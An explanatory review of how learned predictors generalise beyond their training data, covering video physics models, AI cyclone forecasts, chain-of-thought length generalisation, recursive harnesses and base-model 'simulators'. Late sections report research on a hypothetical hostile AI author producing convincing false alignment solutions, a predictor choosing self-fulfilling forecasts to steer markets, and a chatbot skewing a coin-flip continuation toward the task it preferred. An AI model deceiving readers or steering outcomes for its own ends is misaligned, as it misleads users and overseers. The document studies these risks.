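$$T(\theta_0)=T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}+\cdots\right)$$

A full swing of a one-metre pendulum takes 2.01 seconds from 10° and 2.15 seconds from 60°, which is 7.1% longer. The training clips contained little evidence of this difference. The correction for it was only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement, and 1% of the two-second training pieces included swings beyond 45°.

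All six models reproduced resonance, the large swing that builds up when the shaking matches the lamp's natural rhythm. Five of them also kept the lamp on a circular arc and made wide swings take longer. To test the slowing, the researchers showed the models two seconds of a correct swing, then stopped shaking the ceiling and let the lamp swing from 45° or 60°. The typical increase in swing time was between 60% and 132% of the correct amount, depending on the model. The models could have copied the timing from those two seconds, but most of the slowing remained when the researchers replaced them with a false swing whose timing did not depend on its width.

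Given a single starting frame, only Wan2.2 still slowed the wide swings, and only in three of four runs. HunyuanVideo left the lamp motionless at 60°, as if there were no gravity, although it swung the lamp properly when given two seconds of motion ending in the same pose. In the training clips, the lamp always started at rest near the bottom of its swing. A model can therefore produce a wrong video because it fails to work out the starting state, even when it has learned how the motion continues.

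The lamps also test for the copying that Kang and colleagues found. In training, the lengths that set the lamps' natural rhythm ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the swing Wan2.2 predicted implied a length typically within 6.3% of the true one. Copying the nearest training length would have given an error of 14% to 17%.

Pretraining seems to be a large part of the reason. Two small models trained only on the lamp clips had about half the error of Wan2.2 on ordinary test cases, and they also learned the slowing. But they extended the rhythm beyond the training lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan2.2 did so in all 36. Given a picture of three lamps, the small models merged the lamps into one in the middle, where every training clip had its lamp.

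This doesn't overturn the earlier result. The untrained lengths were at most 17% outside the training range, while Kang and colleagues tested speeds up to 50% above their training range. Before fine-tuning on thousands of clips of this one system, none of the models could produce a normal swing. They also did worse on brief events such as collisions, which affect only a few frames, whereas gravity acts on a pendulum in every frame. Wan2.2 learned to generate videos of a rocking block that loses speed each time it hits the floor, but the loss was only 31% of the correct amount.

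### Removing the strongest cyclones from a weather model

Errors outside the training range can be harmful in weather forecasting, because evacuations depend on forecasts of a storm's strength. AI weather models learn to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and make longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as input. FourCastNet, for example, takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later.

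Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet on weather records from 1979 to 2015 without strong tropical cyclones, roughly Category 3 or above. Stronger storms have lower air pressure, so they removed every moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which was a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other models on the full records, and on records with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

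Hurricane Lee in 2023 was typical. The models trained on strong cyclones forecast its rapid strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without strong cyclones never forecast a pressure below 980 hPa within five days, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Similarly, the simulated balls had drifted back towards speeds seen in training.

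The usual scores did not reveal the problem, since all the models forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. Having a quarter less data did not cause the problem, because the models trained with a random quarter removed did about as well as those trained on the full records.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics with very low pressure, but these did not help the models forecast Category 5 tropical cyclones. Such storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water, so the relationship between pressure and wind differs. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the models predicted that Category 5 storms in that ocean would strengthen, and forecast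 pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from models trained on the full records. The models could apply what they had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but could not extend what they had learned about weak cyclones to strong ones.

Even the successful forecasts broke a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds $V$ at a distance $r$ from a cyclone's centre should approximately satisfy

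$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

where $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ depends on the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure. The training data obey this balance, but within about 200 kilometres of the centre the forecasts did not, whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. Like the orbit models, FourCastNet could predict well without the law. Making it obey the balance might therefore not be enough to fix the forecasts of unprecedented storms.

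Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of extreme weather and one model, which needs fairly little computing power, though they expect the failure to extend to other models that learn in the same way. Newer models are better at forecasting cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, which produce a range of possible forecasts, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two adapted for operational use beat a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But the models weren't retrained without strong storms, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a storm stronger than any in their training data.

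Giving rare storms more weight in the loss can't help if the training data contain none. Sun and colleagues see more promise in simulating extreme storms with physics-based models and adding them to the data. The difficulty is placing such a storm in a realistic global weather pattern without teaching the model something unphysical.

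## New combinations, longer problems and the diversity of training data

Kang and colleagues' video experiment increased the variety and the quantity of the training data at the same time. Experiments that train sequence models on artificial tasks can vary the two separately, because researchers can generate any amount of data from any number of tasks.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers to learn a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf w$. A sequence contains 16 pairs of an input $\mathbf x$ and a target $y=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x$ plus noise, and the transformer predicts each target from its input and the earlier pairs. This is next-token prediction with squared error in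 place of log loss. The training sequences came from a fixed pool of $M$ tasks, with fresh inputs and noise each time. The researchers varied $M$, kept the total number of training sequences the same, and tested the transformers on tasks outside the pool.

They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. One assumes that only the tasks in the pool exist. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far:

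$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{pool}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf w_i\,e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25. No predictor can have a lower average loss on the training tasks than this one. This is the same kind of reweighted average that Li and Teng used to explain in-context learning.

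The other predictor, ridge regression, allows every possible task and considers small values of $\mathbf w$ more likely than large ones. When $\mathbf w$ is a single number $w$, its estimate is

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the pool contains only the tasks $y=x$ and $y=-x$. The prompt gives the targets at $x=1$ and $x=2$, which happen to contain no noise, and asks for the target at $x=3$:

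| True rule | Examples in the prompt | Pool predictor | Ridge regression | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=x$ (in the pool) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 3.00 | 2.86 | 3 |
| $y=2x$ (new) | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 3.00 | 5.71 | 6 |

On the new task, $y=2x$, the squared errors are 5 for $y=x$ and 45 for $y=-x$, so the pool predictor assigns almost all its probability to $y=x$. More examples of $y=2x$ would increase that probability further. Ridge regression is slightly worse on the old task, but on the new one it gets closer to the right answer with every example.

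With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformers behaved like the pool predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and with 32,768 they did as well as ridge regression on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences from the same pool eventually made the transformers behave more like the pool predictor, while above it, the extra training made them behave more like ridge regression.

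The training objective alone can't explain this, because the pool predictor would have had a lower training loss. The transformers also beat a blurred version of the pool predictor, even when the researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, so an inability to memorise so many tasks precisely doesn't seem to explain it either. Training a smaller transformer four times as long didn't change its threshold. The transformers therefore seem to have an inductive bias towards the general rule once the pool is varied enough.

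The threshold rose from about 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then to 66,000 as the researchers doubled the length of $\mathbf w$ from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the length.

The new tasks were unfamiliar only in a limited sense. They came from the same bell curve as the tasks in the pool, and all were linear, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could handle a curved rule or much larger numbers. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to count the tasks in web text, so nobody can say whether a language model is above or below such a threshold.

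### The chain-of-thought "mirage"

A model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, might handle new combinations by applying known operations one at a time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* tested this with the letter puzzles described earlier, where the two operations are replacing each letter and moving the first letter to the end. The study trained models from scratch on some pairs of operations, with the intermediate string written out, and tested them on other pairs.

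On the pairs they had trained on, the models got the whole solution right every time. On a new pair, they almost never did:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Written steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–shift, shift–replace | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–shift, shift–replace, shift–shift | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–shift | Shift–replace | 0% | 100% |

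In the first two rows, the models wrote the right steps and then gave the wrong answer. In the last row, they wrote the steps in the order they had learned, and the answer was right only because the order of these operations doesn't matter, so APPL becomes CCYN either way. The written steps were therefore a poor guide to how the models got their answers.

Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of operations failed on problems with a different number. Small changes to the prompt's format also hurt performance, especially an extra token inserted among the letters or operation names.

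The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the puzzles. All of them showed similar trends, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This partly answers the usual objection that small models trained on one artificial task reveal little about large ones trained on most of the web.

But the training data had very little variety, whatever the size of the model. Two operations make only four possible pairs, and training on three of them does little to make a model learn the operations as interchangeable parts. Raventós and colleagues' transformers also failed on new tasks when the pool of training tasks was small. Fine-tuning on such a narrow set may even lead a broadly trained model to predict only those patterns. The failure was also easy to fix, since the models quickly learned a new pair when it made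 up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers acknowledge that natural language is much richer than their puzzles.

The study also includes a theorem, which bounds the expected loss on a test by

$$\text{training loss}+2B\Delta+\text{a sampling term}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how different the test distribution is from the training distribution. If the test contains only problems that never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest loss a model can have. The theorem then allows any result, including a perfect score. It is consistent with the failures but doesn't predict them.

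### When familiar steps add up to an unfamiliar task

A more useful bound must take into account what the new problem shares with the old ones. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) consider a model trained on each step of a task but never on the complete task. For example, it might have to translate English into German after learning only English to French and French to German.

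Suppose the task takes $T$ steps of $k$ tokens each. Let $R_i$ be the model's average loss per token on step $i$ when all the earlier steps are correct, and let $B$ be the largest loss that a single token can incur. The average loss on the final answer then satisfies

$$R_{\text{final}}\le\frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

The proof only needs the chain up to its first mistake. The model always picks its most probable token, so if it picks a wrong one, the correct token had a probability of at most one half and a loss of at least $\log 2$. The average loss over the step's $k$ tokens is then at least $(\log 2)/k$. Since every mistake adds at least this much loss, the chance of a first mistake at step $i$ is at most $kR_i/\log 2$. Adding up these chances and multiplying by $B$ gives the bound.

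For instance, with one token per step and an average loss of 0.001 nats, each step goes wrong at most 0.14% of the time, and a 20-step chain at most 2.9% of the time. With ten tokens per step, the chain goes wrong at most 29% of the time. Liang and colleagues also show that a model can estimate its steps efficiently because it uses the same weights for all of them. If the number of training examples per step stays fixed, the part of the bound that comes from limited data grows only with the square root of $T$, but the errors that remain with unlimited data can still grow in proportion to $T$.

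The most important assumption is that the situations the model meets at each step of the new task have the same distribution as some of its training examples. If they don't, the bound gains an extra term for each step, as large as the biggest difference in average loss that the change in distribution could cause for any model of that kind. The text before each step must also contain everything needed to carry it out.

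These assumptions may not hold during rollout, when the model continues from its own output. The losses $R_i$ assume teacher forcing, where the model is always given the correct earlier steps. After a first mistake, the next step may be unfamiliar, so the proof counts everything from there on as lost. For 1,000 steps at the error rate above, the limit is 144%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. Liang and colleagues point out that their result doesn't guarantee how far the model's own text drifts from the training distribution.

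### Short training problems and long test problems

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on puzzles with five operations, such as reversing a string of symbols or removing duplicates. The three training sets contained almost exactly the same number of steps, arranged in problems of different lengths. At each step, the model wrote the current string and listed the remaining operations.

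| Training problems | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test | 9-step test, no written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 5.7% |

So a model can learn from short problems and solve ones three times as long, provided it writes out the steps. This result is much better than the one in the "mirage" study. It might be due to the greater number of operations, or to the list of remaining operations that the model included in its written steps. No experiment has separated these explanations, but the list helped. In a related test, removing it and the current input from the written steps cut the average accuracy on seven-step problems from 85.4% to 67.6%.

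The results in the table also suggest that individual steps became less reliable in longer problems. If the model trained on single steps had the same error rate per step at every length, its 91.8% on three-step problems would imply 77% on nine-step problems ($0.918^3$), but it scored 22.3%. By the same reasoning, the model trained on three-step problems should have scored 98%, but it scored 79.3%. A likely reason is that the steps were not entirely familiar, since the first step of a nine-step problem includes a list of nine operations and neither model had trained on a list that long.

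Part of the difficulty with length comes from how a transformer represents order. Its attention mechanism compares tokens by their content, so engineers add a position encoding, which indicates where each token is in the sequence. In the simplest version, every position has its own learned vector, so training on sequences of up to 40 tokens leaves the vector for position 41 untrained.

Even if every position is familiar, the model can learn a rule that works only at one length. For example, suppose each digit in an addition problem is a token. The two units digits are three places apart in 653 + 49 and four places apart in 653 + 149. A model trained only on sums whose second number has two digits could learn to add digits that are three places apart, which fails when the second number is longer. One remedy, called position coupling, gives digits with the same place value the same position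 number. The rule "add the digits that share a position number" is then correct at any length. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* cites Cho et al. (2024) as evidence that arithmetic generalises strongly only when the position encoding includes this kind of structure.

Engineers have to know a task's structure before they can build it into a model. Place value is easy to build in for sums, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a legal argument or a novel.

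### Software that keeps each step familiar

Another approach changes the network's input instead of the network itself. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue that transformers are still poor at combining familiar skills, and that developers compensate by training on ever more environments. They recommend putting more of the work into the harness, the software that assembles each prompt and handles the model's output.

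Zhang and Khattab's main example is the Recursive Language Model. The harness keeps a long input outside the prompt, as a variable in a program. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and combines the results. Suppose a model was trained to count the complaints in 100 customer messages by making one call for every ten messages and adding up the answers. With 6,400 messages it needs 640 calls instead of 10, but each call still contains ten messages. They describe such calls as "locally in-distribution". An older design called ReAct adds every action and result to one prompt, which soon grows longer than anything in training.

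A later, fuller version of their work, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), reports that Recursive Language Models generalised to unseen tasks 2 to 64 times longer than those in training, and to new subject areas where the solution had a similar structure. *Reasoning Cache*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, similarly uses the model's ability to summarise to extend written reasoning to about ten times the length seen in training.

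Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, explain why hiding text from a model can help. In an ordinary chain of thought, each step has access to everything written so far, which may include a shortcut. For example, if every training problem that names a certain shop involves a 10% discount, a model could learn to get the discount from the shop's name instead of from the stated rule, and would then fail when the shop changed its discount. The model can't use this shortcut in a recursive call that contains only the price and the rule.

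Yang and colleagues proved that this isolation brings little benefit on problems like those in training. On other problems, a model given all the information can fail even though it can represent the correct rule, because it tends to learn the shortcut, which is simpler, as the wrong leap-year rule was.

A harness could also transfer the wrong habit, such as adding up results when the new task asks for the largest one. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) tested for this in a model fine-tuned for the recursive harness. The fine-tuned model never used the wrong way of combining results more often than the original model did. One drop in accuracy looked like evidence of harm, but its size changed with the random seed. Hurley also notes that Ben Burtenshaw had reproduced the beneficial transfer with Qwen3-4B.

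The method suits tasks that split into separate pieces, such as counting complaints. In a detective novel, a clue in chapter 2 may seem irrelevant until an alibi fails in chapter 9, and a call that contains only one of those chapters would miss the connection. The call that decides how to split the task must also resemble the training data. The generalisation comes from the network and the program together, so these results are consistent with the view that a predictor is reliable only on text like its training data, and they show how much a system can do within that limit.

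### Why small models forget rare tasks

Adding variety to a fixed amount of training data makes each task rarer, and a model may not learn something it seldom encounters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how this depends on the size of the model. They began with a simple network trained on 32 regression tasks, some much more common than others. They proved that the best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility:

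$$\text{utility}=\text{frequency of the task}\times\text{importance of the feature within it}$$

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that in each task the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, while the rare task's most important feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's most important feature.

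Huang and colleagues also found that a small network learned something from each encounter with the rare task, but updates from the common tasks overwrote it before the rare task came up again. A larger network had room to learn the common tasks well. Its errors on them became small and caused only weak updates, so what it had learned about the rare task survived until the next example. In one test, the researchers kept the total number of rare examples the same but presented them in larger batches further apart. The longer gaps made every network perform worse, especially the small ones.

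They then tested the idea on OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted one of two invented tasks into this text. One task required the model to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens, and the other a form of addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. They held back half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing.

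The researchers give the range of frequencies as 7.8 × 10<sup>−3</sup> down to 2.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which they describe as roughly 1,000 examples in every batch of training text down to one example every ten batches. These ranges don't quite match, since the frequencies span a factor of about 325,000 and the example counts span a factor of 10,000. Either way, the larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones did. They also did better on held-out test examples, so they had learned the underlying rule and not just memorised the training examples.

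Measurements of the training updates supported the explanation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text had almost no effect, on average, in the direction that mattered for the ordering task. In the 20-million-parameter model, they often interfered with it, though the size of the effect varied widely between batches.

In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, making a small transformer larger raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalised. A larger network can store more individual tasks before it switches to a general rule. But when a task is rare, the network has to remember scattered examples long enough to find a rule in them, so Huang and colleagues suggest that memorisation can help a model generalise.

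They didn't test models with more than 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long on their data, and they don't claim to explain every benefit of scale. If they are right, though, a developer who wants a model to learn a rare skill may do better by adding examples of it than by building a larger model.

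## What a predictor does when its data allow several continuations

Adding examples helps only if someone knows the correct continuation. A coded sentence or a date in February 2100 has one right answer, whether or not the model finds it, but some unfamiliar prompts have no single right answer. If a prompt is labeled as a research paper from 2045, the right prediction could be the text of a real paper that nobody has written yet, or it could be what usually follows such a heading in the training data, which is text that a present-day author made up.

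### A research paper from 2045

Suppose a base model trained on text up to 2026 receives a paper's title, its authors' names and the date 14 March 2045. As in Li and Teng's account of in-context learning, a good predictor averages over the sources that could have produced this opening. It may be fiction, an ordinary paper with a misprinted date, or a real paper from 2045 that somehow got into the data. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each source, as it did for the hidden states of the three-token cycle (the numbers here are invented):

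| Source | Prior, among texts that look like papers | Chance of the date 2045 | Product | Probability after the date | Probability after a dry abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction set in the future | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.00002 | 79.8% | 28.4% |
| Present-day paper, wrong date | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.000005 | 20.0% | 70.9% |
| Real paper from 2045 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.00000005 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

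The last column assumes that the prompt continues with a dry technical abstract, which is ten times as likely in a real paper as in fiction. The abstract mostly moves probability from one kind of present-day author to the other. With or without the abstract, present-day authors have more than 99% of the weight in the average, so the model writes what one of them would write. Rollout then reinforces this choice, because the model's output becomes part of the prefix. For example, if the model generates a reference to "recent work" from 2024, a real paper from 2045 becomes even less likely.

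The training data barely constrain the prior for real future papers, because every training document dates from before the cutoff. A predictor that gives such papers a probability of one in a million has practically the same log loss as one that gives them zero, but no evidence in the prompt can raise a prior of zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the collection of training data to a camera pointed at the world. The model learns to predict what the camera shows, but the data fit both a camera that stopped at the cutoff and one that will still be running in 2045, so the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns to predict.

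Researchers guessed that models of the time mostly wrote from the standpoint of the present. When they asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022. They acknowledged that this evidence was weak. The model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it when it was dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

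Verb tenses give better evidence of the year a model treats as current. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 base models on prompts such as "In 1960 there", comparing the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms were more probable was, on average, within about 10 months of the end of the model's training data. The study then stated a different current year in the prompt. Across 351 target years, this changed the year that models gave when asked directly in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model told that it is 2045 will therefore usually give that year when asked, but still write about 2035 in the future tense.

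Models also favour the present when a prompt is set in the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tested models on writing as a historical author and found that those trained mainly on recent text could do worse than chance, probably because they rated modern wording as more likely than the authentic answer. A model trained on old text largely avoided this problem.

### The Simulators account

The 2045 example treats the model as having no fixed author of its own. *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an influential pseudonymous essay, makes this the central fact about base models. It calls the trained network a simulator and the characters and authors in the text it generates simulacra. The network is like the laws of physics, and a character is like a person whose body obeys them. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics. Similarly, a base model's wrong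 answer may reflect the author that the prompt implied, not the limit of what the network can produce.

On this account, a base model tries to predict how a text continues, not to answer questions correctly. If a question appears in the style of a forum where people usually get it wrong, a wrong answer is the better prediction. Janus also argues that a predictor's skill is independent of the goals of whatever it predicts, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A better predictor can continue the speech of a fool, a chess champion, a villain or a hero, and the log loss doesn't favour one character's success over another's.

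Janus objects to some people's description of GPT-3 as an agent that wants to predict text well, because such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, for instance by steering a story towards repetition. Training gives no incentive to do this, since under teacher forcing a prediction doesn't change how hard the next one is.

The account explains why a small change to the prompt can greatly change a base model's answers, but it's less useful for predicting which author a given prompt implies. *Simulators* also points out that several "laws" may predict the training data equally well and diverge elsewhere, as the two leap-year rules do, although the analogy with physics suggests that there is one law to learn. The orbit models continued a planet's path almost perfectly without applying the law that produced it, and a network may likewise continue a physicist's prose without carrying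 out the physicist's reasoning.

### Circumstances that the text leaves out

Janus mentions another difficulty, which is that a document's opening omits much of what determined the rest. A doctor's note depends on the patient, and the patient isn't in the note. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, works out the consequences in a small mathematical model, as a companion to an earlier paper, *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* Corielli separates three distributions that people often confuse:

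- the distribution of the next token given the text and the hidden circumstances $z$, such as the facts, the writer's aims and the situation
- the distribution given the text alone, which averages over those circumstances
- the distribution that a trained model has actually learned

The training objective pushes the third towards the second. Even a perfect model would stop there, and the second can be far from the first:

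$$p_{\text{text}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\int p_{\text{full}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},z)\,p(z\mid x_{\le t})\,dz$$

In Corielli's example, a sequence of 0s and 1s comes either from a source that strictly alternates or from a fair coin, with no label showing which. Corielli lets the source change over time, but suppose for simplicity that it stays fixed, that both sources are equally common, and that the sequence so far is 0101. After the first 0, the alternating source always produces 101, and the coin does so one time in eight. The probability that the source alternates is therefore 8/9, and the best prediction gives 0 a probability of 8/9 plus half of 1/9, or 94.4%, of coming next.

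The 94.4% figure is exactly right over all sequences that begin this way. But if this sequence came from the coin, the true probability is 50%, and the predictor's expected loss on the next token is 2.13 bits instead of 1. More training can't help, because the predictor already has the right probabilities for the text. Raising the temperature makes the output less confident, but it also causes more mistakes on sequences that really do alternate.

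A signal from outside the text can help, such as a search result or information from someone who knows the source. Corielli proves that a signal pointing to the coin makes the coin the more likely source only if the signal's reliability is greater than the probability the text gave to the alternating source. Here that threshold is 8/9, or 88.9%. If a signal that is right 80% of the time points to the coin, the alternating source still has a probability of 67%. If the signal is right 95% of the time, that probability falls to 30%. The model must also have learned what the signal means. By the same logic, the date on the 2045 paper isn't reliable enough, since invented and mistaken dates are far more common than documents from the future.

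These results follow from Bayes' rule, but they don't show how often hidden circumstances matter in real text. Much of that text includes the relevant circumstances. A proof, for example, usually includes its assumptions.

### Using a predictor to obtain useful work

If a model continues a document as its likely author would, a user could describe a document by an exceptionally good author and get work of that quality. Hubinger and colleagues examine this idea using the example of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. When they gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a fair guess at how an article with that title would continue. When they labelled the article a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model began to outline what it called a full solution.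 They note that text presented as a solution need not be the model's best attempt at finding one.

A prompt can specify what a document looks like, but not what is true in the world that produced it. One proposal for narrowing the possibilities is to tag every training document with its real date and web address. A user could then ask for a page from a named website in 2045, and the date would be less likely to come from fiction or a misprint. Training on documents in date order would also give the model practice at predicting later text from earlier text.

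When a prompt describes good enough work, the most likely author may no longer be a human. A record of an extraordinarily strong chess game probably came from human champions in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a chess program. Similarly, the better the research that a prompt describes, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. This is a problem because the AI might have its own aims and write something designed to mislead its readers.

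Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to human researchers solving a problem within a year, and one in 10,000 to a hidden, hostile AI that would be certain to publish a convincing false solution. If a prompt then shows a solution, the model's probabilities make the hostile AI 100 times as likely as the human researchers to have written it. The predictor's imitation of such an author could do harm even if the predictor itself is neither hostile nor very capable.

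Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies. The user could ask only for work that people might plausibly have done, or describe a world in which a disaster had stopped the manufacture of advanced chips, making powerful AI unlikely. The user could also divide the work into many short projects, each believable as human work. But feeding the result of one project into the next would bring the problem back, because a year's research that appears overnight is a sign of an AI author. They also concede that the method is safest if hostile AI was unlikely to appear anyway.

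The argument depends on very small probabilities that nobody can inspect, and on the model combining them correctly. A model that treats July snow in New York as plausible may not infer who wrote its prompt that carefully. It is easier to accept the weaker conclusion that a request for superhuman work changes the implied author. In the researchers' tests, GPT-3.5 finished one article on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer".

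### Predictions that influence their own outcome

Another risk arises when people act on a prediction. Suppose investors follow a model's forecasts of whether a share price will fall:

| Forecast chance of a fall | What investors do | Actual chance of a fall | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Sell | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 50% | Nothing | 50% | 1 bit |
| 5% | Buy | 5% | 0.29 bits |

All three forecasts are correct once the model has made them. The first and last are more accurate than the honest "50%", and equally accurate as each other. A system that chose its forecasts for accuracy would therefore choose to move the market. Hubinger and colleagues worry that on a larger scale such a system would push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, which isn't generally what people want.

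Ordinary training neither rewards nor penalises this behaviour. The model's predictions had no effect on the historical text it learned from, so the data contain no case in which allowing for such an effect would have changed the loss. Janus's point about teacher forcing is a reason to think that a pure predictor won't steer events, but we can't tell from it what the model will do once people act on its output.

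One proposed way to keep a forecast from affecting the outcome it describes is to let a random number decide whether anyone will read it, and to ask the model what will happen if nobody does. This works less well if other AI systems predict the model's answer and act on their predictions.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger writes that later experience supported the more hopeful part of the 2023 argument, because training on prediction alone had continued to produce predictors and not agents, even in much larger models. He lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone would cause a catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%. He was more concerned about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, which rewards a model for the consequences of its actions.

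### How far this applies after post-training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that much of this account also holds for chatbots. It proposes that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many whose text the base model can already continue. Each training example works like evidence in Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the kinds of character who would give the reply in that example.

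Post-trained models reportedly still behave much like base models when the text isn't laid out as a conversation. Given only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a data file and completed the file.

In another of their tests, the prompt was an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a harmless question about dice, and tails meant that it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails exchanged, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The coin flip belongs to the user's part of the text, so pure prediction gives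 no reason to favour either side. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is probably too strong to say that a post-trained model is still only a predictor with updated evidence.

Fine-tuning can also leave several continuations open. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to give outdated bird names. The models then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. One answer was that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

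Marks and colleagues explain this by asking who would use such names. Suppose a nineteenth-century writer uses a certain old name half the time and a present-day writer uses it 1% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the older writer by 50. Even if those odds start at one in a million, four examples would make the nineteenth-century writer about six times as likely as the modern one.

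A present-day assistant that uses old names only for birds would fit the fine-tuning examples perfectly, and so would a nineteenth-century character, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't distinguish the narrow rule from the broad one. A simple reading of Bayes' rule might well favour the narrow one, since chatbots often follow odd instructions and never date from the nineteenth century. The models' answers nevertheless show an inductive bias towards changing the whole character.

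That bias also has limits. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on data with the years shifted, the year implied by verb tense reached the target in only one of them. So a model can give answers that fit another period while its verb tenses still fit the date when its original training data ended.

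## Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date

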